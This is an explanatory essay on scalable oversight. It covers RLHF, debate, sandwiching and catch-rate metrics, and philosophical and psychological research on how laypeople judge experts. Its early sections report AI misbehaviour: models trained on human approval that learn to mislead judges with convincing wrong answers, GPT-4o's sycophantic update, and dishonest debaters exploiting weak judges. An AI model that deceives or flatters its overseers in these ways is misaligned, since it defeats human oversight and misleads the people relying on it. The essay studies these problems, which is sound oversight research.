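# Lay judges of expert questions as a stand-in for humans overseeing superhuman AI

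## Why lay people are asked to judge expert questions

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them on the supervised task. These methods are hard to test because, if an AI system knows more about a question than every human does, no human can reliably say whether the supervision worked. Researchers can work around this by using the knowledge gap between lay people and specialists. They recruit participants who know less than the AI about a field such as medicine or law, have them judge its answers, and compare their verdicts with those of specialists. The participants stand in for humans in general, who might one day all know less than the AI they supervise.

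The people in these studies differ mainly in their training. A lay overseer has no training in the field of the question. An adjacent-domain overseer, such as a physicist judging an answer about contract law, has advanced training in a different field. An expert has training in the field itself, and the expert's judgement serves as the reference. The expertise gap is the difference in accuracy between specialists and non-specialists on the same questions.

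### How human judgements train a model

People worry about the quality of human judges because developers train AI models on human judgements. A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it is a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows one such model naming the US president of 2006 and then continuing with unrelated scraps of web page text. Developers train such models further to answer questions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a central part of that training.

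Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three steps. The developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good replies, so that it follows instructions. Then the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rank or compare them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that this last step usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from where the model started.

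A standard reward model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a number $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This formula has no term for correctness. Suppose 60 out of 100 judges prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. The reward model fits their choices by scoring the wrong answer about 0.4 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40), and the last step of training then makes answers of that kind more likely. This can happen even with diligent, unprejudiced judges if they cannot tell which answer is right.

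RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows the first stage. Lambert also describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as code that must pass a set of tests. Human judges matter less where a good automatic check exists, but most medical and legal advice has none. Developers can also have another AI model compare the answers, which is cheap. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the trained model may then inherit the biases of the model that judged it, and somebody still has to find out whether it has.

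### When plausible and correct come apart

Models produce convincing errors even when no gullible human is grading them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student in a hard exam. If the grading gives no credit for admitting uncertainty, guessing improves the score, and the guesses come out as plausible falsehoods. Human judges would discourage guessing if they could recognise it, but otherwise they may reward it.

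Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure that second case. They distinguished whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how it scores on a reward model that imitates the person. Training directly raises the reward model's score, and correctness rises only as far as that score tracks it. The tasks were reading comprehension on long stories, judged by 35 hired readers with three minutes per question, and programming, judged by 10 students with ten minutes per program. After RLHF, people approved of more of the model's output, though it was barely more often correct. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the rate at which readers accepted the wrong answer rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

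These figures probably overstate the effect, perhaps by a lot. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that in the reading task the reward model never saw the story. The model in training saw the story cut so short that some 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what was left. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, so its main way to earn reward is to sound right. When they fixed the set-up for one of the two reading conditions and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gamed the reward. The newer model didn't game the reward with the shortened stories either, though its accuracy stayed near chance, so the original result looks fragile for more than one reason. They did not repeat the study with human readers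 or re-run the other two conditions.

Chandna and colleagues nonetheless accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, using among other things an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some in-house expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, then found that the model was flattering people and validating their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it within days. The episode is good evidence that approval and quality can diverge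 in a real product. It is weak evidence about whether an untrained person can spot a wrong diagnosis, because the dissenting testers were specialists in how models behave and objected more to the model's manner than to factual errors.

### Two experts and a lay judge

The idea of using lay judges and expert questions to study human oversight of superhuman AI predates ChatGPT. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) started from the ways a human judge can fall short, including missing knowledge. Deciding whether an injury counts as malpractice may require knowledge of both medicine and law, and a sufficiently advanced AI might draw on deeper expertise than any human has. They expected such systems to give answers that "sound plausible but are wrong in nonobvious ways", with no intent to deceive. A system trained on human verdicts might have no standard of truth apart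 from what the judges preferred.

They wanted to test debate as a remedy. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human reads the exchange and names a winner. Each debater gains only by winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The hope is that the judge can follow and check an argument they could never have come up with themselves.

Whether this works depends on the judge, and Irving and Askell thought there might be a threshold of ability above which debate helps and below which it fails. If the judge is good enough, the honest debater can improve their judgment by pointing to the relevant fact or naming the bias that is getting in the way. If the judge is too weak, the dishonest debater finds the weakness and exploits it, making their judgment worse. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition and gave two ways it could be wrong: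 the range of ability between failure and success could be very wide, or the threshold could differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also did not assume that knowing a subject makes someone a good judge of arguments about it. They left open whether judging skill carries over from one field to another, which bears directly on whether an overseer from an adjacent field should do better than a layperson.

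Language models in 2019 could not hold a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed to run the experiment with people in all the roles: two experts in some field, one told to lie, and a layperson as judge. Debate is meant for questions where no other source of truth exists, but on those questions nobody can check whether it gave the right answer. They therefore proposed using questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, so that the result can be checked.

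Their list of requirements for a usable task runs to nine, the last two of them optional or ideal. These matter most for everything later researchers did with lay judges:

- The true answer is known independently of the debate.
- False answers are plausible, and the judge doesn't know the answer beforehand.
- The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise one could just ask the judge.
- Nobody can settle the matter by writing out a full proof within the space allowed.
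- The judge can check some facts, by recognising or looking them up. A debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw would be useless.
- Nothing in a liar's voice, face or hesitation gives the lie away, since an AI would show no such signs.

They added that there must be enough questions, judges and debaters for statistics, and that the tasks should ideally be realistic. Some of these requirements conflict. Questions with agreed answers tend to have false answers that look silly, and people who know a field well have seldom practised lying about it. This lack of practice biases the results by making judges look better than they are, because an honest debater can beat a clumsy liar more easily.

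Irving and Askell tried a few such debates informally, among people at OpenAI. One was about whether two classes of computational problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently. BPP contains those that a computer can solve efficiently if it may flip coins and make an occasional error. The debaters wrote the transcript with very little input from the lay judge in the room, so that tone and expression would not reveal who was lying. The judge picked the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected it, but did not know what the judge was thinking.

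In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout, and other people saw the transcript afterwards. The exchange shows how a checkable fact can help a layperson judge. One debater claimed to have a fast algorithm and described a step of it. The other used the one Wikipedia sentence the rules allowed to cite the principle that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one, then showed by arithmetic that they would not add up to one after the claimed step. All the judges picked the honest debater.

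Letting the judge ask questions may have fixed the problem, but the topic changed along with the format. The judges were also few and came from around an AI company, and Irving and Askell said that the transcripts were examples and should not count as data. The quantum question had no proven answer either, so the opinion both debaters shared served as the truth. I think the failure in the first debate is the more instructive of the two, because it happened before anyone began weighing the arguments.

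### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a version with a real model in place of the human debaters. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model released the year before. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of text about illness, plausibly enough to give better advice than strangers on the internet, but it tended to imitate those strangers when asked a question. The problem was how people who know less medicine than the model could get the best of its knowledge out of it, and how they would know that they had succeeded. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a later study of people checking AI answers, credits Cotra with the proposal and Irving and Askell with anticipating it.

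Cotra's answer was to place the model between two groups of people, one less capable than it at the task and one more capable, and to look for ways of helping the weaker group reproduce the judgements of the stronger. Hence the name sandwiching. In terms of accuracy the condition is

$$\text{lay accuracy} < \text{model accuracy} < \text{expert accuracy}$$

Both inequalities are needed. If lay people already beat the model, they can supervise it without any special method. If the model beats the experts, nobody can score the result. A set of questions therefore stops working as a sandwich once models overtake the experts on it.

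*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest description of the procedure and reports the first experiment to follow it.

1. The researchers choose a task that satisfies the condition above.
2. Lay participants try to get reliable performance out of the model. They may question it, compare its answers to differently worded prompts, have it criticise itself, or retrain it. They may not use any help from experts, and that includes anything experts have already written.
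3. They stop when they are convinced that the model now does the task properly.
4. Only then do the experts come in. They evaluate the result and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision.
5. The researchers revise the method and start again, until they can say whether methods of this type work on the task, how often they fail and how bad the failures are.

The rule in the second step makes the exercise hard. It bars expert help because a method that relied on doctors along the way would be no use on a question beyond all doctors. Anyone who just wanted a good medical chatbot would hire doctors at the start. In Bowman and colleagues' medical example, the non-clinicians must get the model to give only appropriate advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature at any point. The model has memorised a lot of good research, but also a lot of outdated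 and debunked research and uninformed social media posts. The non-clinicians could start by asking in many different ways and accepting only what the model says consistently and for reasonable-sounding reasons. That might well fail, since the model can repeat a popular error as consistently as a fact. The experts at the end are there to catch such a failure, but the programme aims for a method that works on the first attempt without them.

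A cheaper variant replaces the experts with an answer key, typically by using multiple-choice questions from an existing test. However, an answer key does not show how well an expert could have done with the same model.

The design is still in use, sometimes with language models in place of people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to non-experts who specify a website for an AI to build. In most trials, one language model played the non-expert and another scored the result, with smaller checks on real people. Experiments like this can compare methods of supervision cheaply, but how well their results apply to human laypeople depends on how closely the model imitates them.

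An expertise gap is also different from a time limit and from hidden information. Under a time limit, the judge could find the answer but doesn't have enough time, as with the readers in the study by Wen and colleagues. When information is hidden, the judge would understand the decisive material but isn't allowed to see it.

### Scoring the overseer

Besides the three accuracies in the sandwich, a study needs a fourth. Unassisted accuracy is the share of questions a person gets right without the AI's help, and assisted accuracy is the share with it. The share of the gap closed puts the improvement on a scale that runs from the layperson to the expert:

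$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{assisted lay} - \text{unassisted lay}}{\text{expert} - \text{unassisted lay}}$$

The figure is 0 if the help made no difference, 1 if it brought lay people up to the experts' level, and negative if they would have done better alone. When experts barely outscore unaided lay people, the denominator is tiny and the figure means little.

A more serious problem is that a layperson can close part of the gap without supervising anything. The model in a sandwich is better than the layperson by construction, so the layperson can improve just by copying its answers. Adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it is called deference. Distinguishing deference from good judgement requires a measure other than overall accuracy, such as the catch rate, which is the share of questions the overseer gets right among those the AI gets wrong.

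An invented example shows how the two measures can differ. Out of 100 questions, the AI gets 70 right, experts get 94, and lay people on their own get 54. The lay people then work with two versions of the AI, one that gives only answers and one that adds confident explanations.

| Lay overseers | Right where the AI is right (of 70) | Right where the AI is wrong (of 30) | Overall accuracy | Share of the gap closed | Catch rate |
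|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 39 | 15 | 54% | 0% | 50% |
| AI with bare answers | 56 | 18 | 74% | 50% | 60% |
| AI with confident explanations | 65 | 9 | 74% | 50% | 30% |
| Copying the AI every time | 70 | 0 | 70% | 40% | 0% |

Judged by overall accuracy, the two versions of the AI are equally good, and both teams beat the AI alone. But the explanations halved the catch rate and took it below what the same people managed with no AI at all. They made people readier to accept the AI's answers, right and wrong alike, and the gains on the 70 questions exactly hid the losses on the 30. In general, if the AI is right on a share $m$ of the questions and the overseer gets a share $k$ of those right, then

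$$\text{assisted accuracy} = m \cdot k + (1 - m) \cdot \text{catch rate}$$

As $m$ approaches 1, the second term approaches 0, so the better the model, the harder it is to tell from its overseers' accuracy whether they would notice a mistake.

When the judge only has to accept or reject an answer, the catch rate is 100% minus the share of wrong answers that judges accept. The first pair of figures from Wen and colleagues therefore means that the catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. Chandna and colleagues raised doubts about how the model became so persuasive, but not about how the readers' verdicts were counted.

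The catch rate is based on few questions when the model is good. If the AI is right on 95 questions out of 100, only five wrong answers are left to catch, so one lucky guess moves an overseer's catch rate by 20 percentage points. Researchers can pick questions they know the model gets wrong, but then overseers see errors far more often than they would in ordinary use, and people who keep finding mistakes may look harder for them.

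## Arguments about whether a layperson can judge an expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Anyone who must judge an answer without knowing the subject has a version of this problem, including the lay judge in the expert debates that Irving and Askell proposed. Philosophers and sociologists of science have argued about it for decades but have run few experiments.

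### Taking an expert's word

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He argues that such beliefs can be rational. Suppose that A, a cancer researcher, has evidence that laetrile does not cure cancer, and B, a layperson, has none. B may lack the training to do the research, the talent to acquire the training, and even the knowledge to understand A's results. But B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, for example because other researchers recommend A, and Hardwig holds that this is enough to make B's belief rational. Otherwise, he argues, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of its knowledge.

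Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper whose 99 authors measured 47 rare events. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig argues that a layperson may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one, so the rational layperson lets the expert overrule it even if it still seems good. He makes an exception for evidence about the expert, such as signs that the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Laypeople need this evidence more than other experts do, since experts can test the arguments themselves. Hardwig also claimed that a person's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says.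 In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi rejects this last claim but agrees that people depend on experts.

This advice works only when the experts agree. Hardwig concedes that if they disagree and B cannot rank them, B should suspend judgement or admit that any choice between them has no rational basis.

### A novice and two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this case in *Experts* (2001) and was somewhat more hopeful. A novice hears two self-proclaimed experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinion on the subject, or none solid enough to test the experts against, and cannot become an expert before having to decide. Either speaker may be a fraud, because Goldman counts people as experts only if they have a large body of true beliefs about the field and the skill to use them to answer new questions.

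A novice could try to answer the question directly or work out which speaker is more reliable. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), Goldman and his successors chose the second approach because training gives experts such an advantage on the question. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

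One way to use an argument is to follow it, which requires good reason to accept the premises and seeing that they support the conclusion. Novices can rarely do this. Much of what an expert says is esoteric, Goldman's word for statements that the novice has no way to check. He calls statements that outsiders can also check exoteric. Even a novice who accepts all the premises may be unable to tell how strongly they support the conclusion, and the two experts will usually disagree about that too.

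A novice can also judge two experts by how they perform in a debate. If Smith answers every piece of evidence Jones raises, and Jones never answers Smith's, that is some evidence that Smith knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. But the novice cannot check the answers, and Smith could be making them up. Speed and fluency are even weaker evidence, because people can practise them. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's point that a speaker's manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in court.

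Counting the other experts on each side looks safer, but Goldman shows with some probability theory that it depends on how they formed their opinions. Let $X$ be the event that one expert believes a claim $H$, and $Y$ the event that another expert believes it. Learning that both do multiplies the novice's odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

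Suppose the expert behind $X$ believes 80% of the true claims of this kind and 40% of the false ones. The left-hand fraction is then 2, and even odds become 2 to 1. If the other expert investigated separately and is equally reliable, the right-hand fraction is also 2, and the odds rise to 4 to 1. But if the other expert believes whatever the colleague believes, that fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1, however many such followers there are. The same is true of people who repeat the colleague's opinion only some of the time, as long as they repeat it equally often when it is true and when it is false.

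Near-unanimity among experts who criticise one another's work gives a novice a real reason to believe them, but a modest majority gives little reason unless the novice knows who relied on whom. Goldman assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their leaders than evolutionary scientists do, so he would not tell a novice to side with the creationists even if there were more of them. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but objects that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. The number of followers can be informative in at least one case, when they chose their leader with care and the novice does not know how reliable the leader is.

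Credentials are also a form of agreement, because a degree or licence shows that established experts were satisfied with someone's methods and knowledge. They help to separate trained people from untrained ones, but help much less when both speakers have them, and they are only as reliable as the field that awards them. Goldman cites the mental health profession as a doubtful case, where the psychologist Robyn Dawes saw little proven expertise despite plenty of credentials.

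Evidence of bias is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Distortion may not explain the whole difference, because companies may have sponsored work mainly on drugs they expected to do well. Still, if a novice knows that only one of two speakers has something to gain, that is a reason to prefer the other. That reason disappears when both have a stake, and outsiders struggle to detect a bias that a whole field shares.

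Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check some past answers without expertise, because a claim that only experts can assess now may be one that anybody can assess later. In Goldman's example, untrained people cannot check today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to. Likewise, a car owner who cannot judge a mechanic's diagnosis can see whether the car starts after the repair. Medical results are harder to judge because many patients recover without treatment, so the novice has to know whether treated patients do better than untreated ones. When there are thousands of possible answers, repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Proven experts can also train other people and vouch for them, which extends the novice's trust to many people whose records nobody has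 checked. But novices often have no track record available when they need one, and a juror cannot go out and collect it.

### Fields without a visible test

Track records are no help where outsiders cannot recognise success. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if an average adult can recognise some of its successes, and subtle if not. Axe-throwing is obvious: hand the supposed expert an axe and point to a target. Aeronautical engineering is obvious as a whole, because planes rarely fall down. That gives outsiders a reason to trust the field's licences and peer review, even if they cannot follow a single paper. Number theory is a plausible example of a subtle field, since to Nguyen's untrained eye a good proof looks no different from mechanically generated garbage. (Software that checks proofs step by step now gives outsiders a test for some of them.)

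A subtle field may have links to an obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors work, so outsiders have indirect grounds for trusting particle physicists. Nguyen calls a subtle field without such links a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise other experts. Likely examples are morality and aesthetics, and perhaps philosophy. Other fields come close temporarily. Nguyen's example, taken from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, which outsiders found very hard to check.

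Another philosopher, Michael Cholbi, had argued that moral experts are useless as advisers, because people who need their advice cannot recognise them and people who can recognise them do not need it. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere in between. Someone with partial knowledge may notice that a friend keeps raising points they had missed and that prove, on reflection, to be important. This is a good reason to rate the friend's judgement above their own.

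Using one's own judgement to choose advisers works only if that judgement is roughly sound to begin with. Someone whose judgement is badly off will choose bad advisers, hear them agree and become more confident, even without being lazy or acting in bad faith. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Listening to everyone equally does not solve this problem. In computer models by Bert Baumgaertner, which Nguyen discusses, doing so gave good results only when the models assumed that confident speakers were more likely to be right.

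### Knowledge that experts cannot write down

Goldman set aside skills such as playing the violin and concentrated on intellectual expertise, though he admitted that the boundary is not sharp. Tacit knowledge, which lies on that boundary, is the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for knowledge shown in skilled practice that its holder cannot fully put into words. In a passage that Hardwig quotes, Polanyi and Harry Prosch imagine a layperson who is given the use of an observatory to check a statement in astronomy. This person might well wreck the instruments before making any observation. If they did get a result that contradicted the astronomers, they could rightly assume that they had made a mistake. Access to the evidence is not enough to check an expert's claim if the layperson lacks the trained sense of when an observation has gone wrong.

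The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think outsiders can acquire a field's tacit knowledge without doing the work, by talking to the people who do it. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as its practitioners do. People acquire interactional expertise through long immersion in practitioners' conversation, not from books and lectures. Collins and Evans's boldest hypothesis, which they say may be wrong, is that someone with only interactional expertise could, in principle, speak so fluently that no verbal test could distinguish them from a practitioner.

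Collins is their main example. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. He could not do their calculations or help build their instruments, but he learned to argue with them. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise enough, and that the greater length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins comments that this looks decisive to a reader who has followed the science so far. He then asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a set-up that the large detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new set-up could bring new noise, though only of a kind that he thought would take boring hard work to deal with.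 A layperson could have understood Barish's whole argument without noticing what was missing. Even so, Collins accepted that the decision belonged to Barish.

Practitioners also know which papers to ignore. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper that linked gamma-ray bursts to gravitational waves he believed he had detected years earlier. To outsiders it looked like it might win a Nobel prize. Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists about it and found that none of them had read it, because Weber had lost all credibility with them. A layperson could not have learned from the paper that these physicists no longer trusted Weber.

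### Could physicists pick out the sociologist?

The best-known evidence for interactional expertise is a test that *Nature* reported in 2006 and Collins (2016) describes in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine more physicists from the field then read both sets of answers, without names, and had to say which were Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two took Collins for the real physicist.

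The test's conditions helped Collins. Mathematical questions were excluded, nobody asked about personal matters such as a PhD supervisor, and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of an earlier book by Collins and Evans, objected that one mathematical problem would have exposed him. Collins and Evans had defended the ban by arguing that physicists do not use mathematics in meetings or when refereeing papers, and that many do not need it at all. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to the work. The test was also small, with seven questions and one real physicist for comparison. The seven verdicts of "can't tell" may mean that Collins understood the field, or that the questions, without mathematics, gave the judges too little to go on.

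In 2015 Collins ran a larger test that is also more informative about lay judges. It had eight questions, including one about which sources of noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Collins again answered the questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Several groups then marked the answers, in random order, from 1 ("does not know") to 4 ("knows"), for a maximum total of 32. Collins later added two markers from other branches of physics.

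| Markers | Gravitational-wave physicists' answers | Collins's answers | Astronomers' answers | Social scientists' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| Collins | 23 | 28 | 13 | 11 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| 2 physicists from other specialities | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 other social scientists | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |

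The specialists placed Collins close to their colleagues and well above astronomers who worked down the corridor. Of the two physicists from other specialities, one gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everybody else 18 or 19, while the other's marks were close to random. The two social scientists in the bottom row gave everyone much the same mark. Collins takes this to show that the public are very easy to fool, because all experts look alike to them. That is a lot to conclude from two people, though it is what we would expect from Goldman's account of esoteric statements.

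Collins also wrongly thought that all the physicists were mistaken about the underground detector. He was thinking of the changing gravitational pull of moving air, which had been the accepted concern ten years earlier. The physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more, and Collins had missed the change because he now met with physicists less often. Interactional expertise fades without regular contact, and the person losing it may not notice.

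The Physics World reviewer also thought that Collins and Evans were generalising from a single case study, though a very thorough one. According to a review in American Scientist, their account suits problems that clearly belong to one specialty but works less well when many specialties compete. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) wanted a broader definition that would include anyone able to talk productively with experts. Collins and Evans replied that this would include people who only believe they understand, such as parents convinced that the MMR vaccine had caused their child's autism.

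### Which questions a layperson should be able to judge

Laypeople should do best when the result soon becomes visible, as with the repaired car. If they have to decide before then, their best chance is a dispute that depends on something they can check themselves, such as a sum, a quotation or a contradiction between two statements. Irving and Askell ran a debate of this kind about quantum computing. Having somebody point to the decisive statement may matter a great deal, because a layperson may not know which of fifty to check.

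Laypeople are likely to do badly when an answer goes wrong by leaving something out, as Barish's argument did until Collins asked about power recycling. They are also likely to do badly when the answer depends on how much weight a particular study deserves, or on an observation that takes practice to make. Any one field will contain some questions that laypeople can judge and some that they can't. A layperson may be able to catch a doctor's arithmetic mistake in working out a dose but have no idea whether the diagnosis fits the symptoms. They may also not realise that they can't judge a question, since, as Collins and Evans remark, a clear explanation of science can make people feel that they understand it when they don't. Their confidence is then likely to be a poor guide to whether they are right.

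Laypeople should also do worse when judging two unsigned answers on a sheet of paper than they would with the same question in everyday life. In everyday life they can ask who is speaking, who agrees, who is paying and how the speaker's earlier advice turned out. With unsigned answers they must rely on the arguments, which novices find hard to follow and can easily misread as a performance.

Writers disagree about whether training in a neighbouring field helps someone judge an expert. The Physics World reviewer expected a physicist from another specialty to referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist fluent in the field, because the physicist would have general experience with mathematics, instruments and data. Collins thinks expertise is much narrower than that. The astronomers' low marks in the 2015 test support him, although answering questions is a different task from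 refereeing. The marking itself does not settle the question, because only one of the two physicists who marked the answers picked out the specialists.

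## Laboratory studies of how experts and novices understand problems

Psychologists have tried to find out in the laboratory what experts have that Goldman's novice lacks, first by studying chess players and later physicists and doctors. Most of them studied how people solve problems, and they rarely asked anyone to check another person's solution. Their results still suggest why a layperson might read a wrong answer closely and miss the error.

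### What a chess master sees in five seconds

*Expertise in Problem Solving* (Chi, Glaser and Rees, 1981) describes how the psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared the thinking of chess masters and weaker players. At first he found almost no differences. Both groups searched in the same way and looked no more than five moves ahead, though the masters spent their time on better moves. But he found a large difference in memory. After a glance at a position from a real game, masters could put nearly every piece back in its place, and weaker players could not.

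Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt as much of it as possible on an empty board. They saw five positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, and five from the end. They also saw four positions in which Chase and Simon had moved the pieces to random squares.

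The master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the middle-game positions, the club player eight and the beginner four. The master's advantage disappeared on the scrambled boards, where all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, so the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon explained that everyone can hold only about five items in mind for a short time, but an item for the master is a familiar group of four or five pieces. Recognising a position made little difference. In a further test with nine positions, the master recognised four and recalled 83% of the pieces in those, against 79% in the rest.

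Three players is a very small sample, and later experiments have generally found that strong players keep a slight advantage even on random boards. The main result has held up well in chess, and researchers have found similar results in other fields. According to Chi and colleagues, skilled electronics technicians redraw a circuit diagram from memory by function, one amplifier or filter at a time, while novices group symbols that are close together.

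Norman's (2005) review, *Research in clinical reasoning*, found that attempts to repeat the chess result on recall with doctors failed far more often than they succeeded. A chess player has to keep track of every piece, but a doctor gains little by remembering everything about a patient. The exceptions came from kidney medicine, where much of the skill lies in making sense of a set of laboratory values. So good recall is not a general sign of expertise. Still, experts in all these fields seem to notice meaningful patterns that a person who has not learned them cannot find by looking harder.

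### Sorting physics problems

The best-known study of this kind in physics is *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981). Eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics received 24 mechanics problems from a textbook, typed on cards. Without using pencil and paper, they grouped the problems by how similarly they would solve them.

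The PhD students took longer over the first sort, averaging 45 seconds per problem to the undergraduates' 30. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and when people sorted the cards again, they nearly reproduced their own first piles. But the two groups put different problems together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two about blocks on sloping planes. Six of the eight PhD students instead paired one of those sloping-plane problems with a problem about a spring, because conservation of energy solves both. Chi and colleagues call the objects and terms in a problem its surface structure and the law that solves it its deep structure.

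Surface and deep structure often go together in textbooks, so Chi and colleagues then wrote a second set of 20 problems in which the same objects appeared with different laws. For this set, they report one sorter at each level of training. An undergraduate sorted by objects, with piles for springs, sloping planes and "always a block of some mass hanging down". A physics professor sorted all but one of the problems by the law the researchers intended. A fourth-year student fell in between, sorting by law but making separate piles for force problems with springs and those with pulleys.

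### Checking a worked solution

Two problems in the second set are identical except for the question at the end. In both, a man lowers himself to the ground by holding a rope that runs over a frictionless pulley to a lighter block. The solver must find the tension in the rope in one version and the man's speed when he lands in the other. Chi and colleagues class the first as a force problem and the second as an energy problem.

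With some invented numbers, let the man weigh 60 kg and the block 40 kg, let the drop be 4 metres, and take gravity as 10 m/s². To get the tension $T$, one writes down the forces on each of them, where $a$ is the acceleration they share:

$$600 - T = 60a \qquad\qquad T - 400 = 40a$$

Adding the two equations gives $200 = 100a$, so $a$ is 2 m/s² and the tension is 480 newtons.

The quickest way to the speed is to follow the energy. The man loses $60 \times 10 \times 4 = 2400$ joules of height energy and the block gains $40 \times 10 \times 4 = 1600$. The remaining 800 joules go into the motion of both, so

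$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times v^2 = 800$$

and he lands at 4 m/s. A solver could also get the speed from the forces, with one more step. But the tension drops out of the energy calculation, so that calculation on its own cannot answer the first question.

Suppose a novice has to check this solution to the second problem: "Energy is conserved, so the man's height energy turns into energy of motion. Therefore $mgh = \frac{1}{2}mv^2$, the mass cancels, and $v = \sqrt{2 \times 10 \times 4}$, or about 8.9 m/s." Conservation of energy is the right principle, the formula is standard, and the arithmetic is correct, but the solution applies the principle to the man alone, when two-thirds of the energy he loses goes into lifting the block. A physicist might not need any algebra to reject the answer, because 8.9 m/s is how fast the man would land if he let go of the rope.

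A wrong answer to the first problem can seem just as credible. Someone might reason that the tension must be 400 newtons because the rope holds up a 40 kg block. That would be correct if the block were hanging still, but it is accelerating upward, so the rope has to pull harder.

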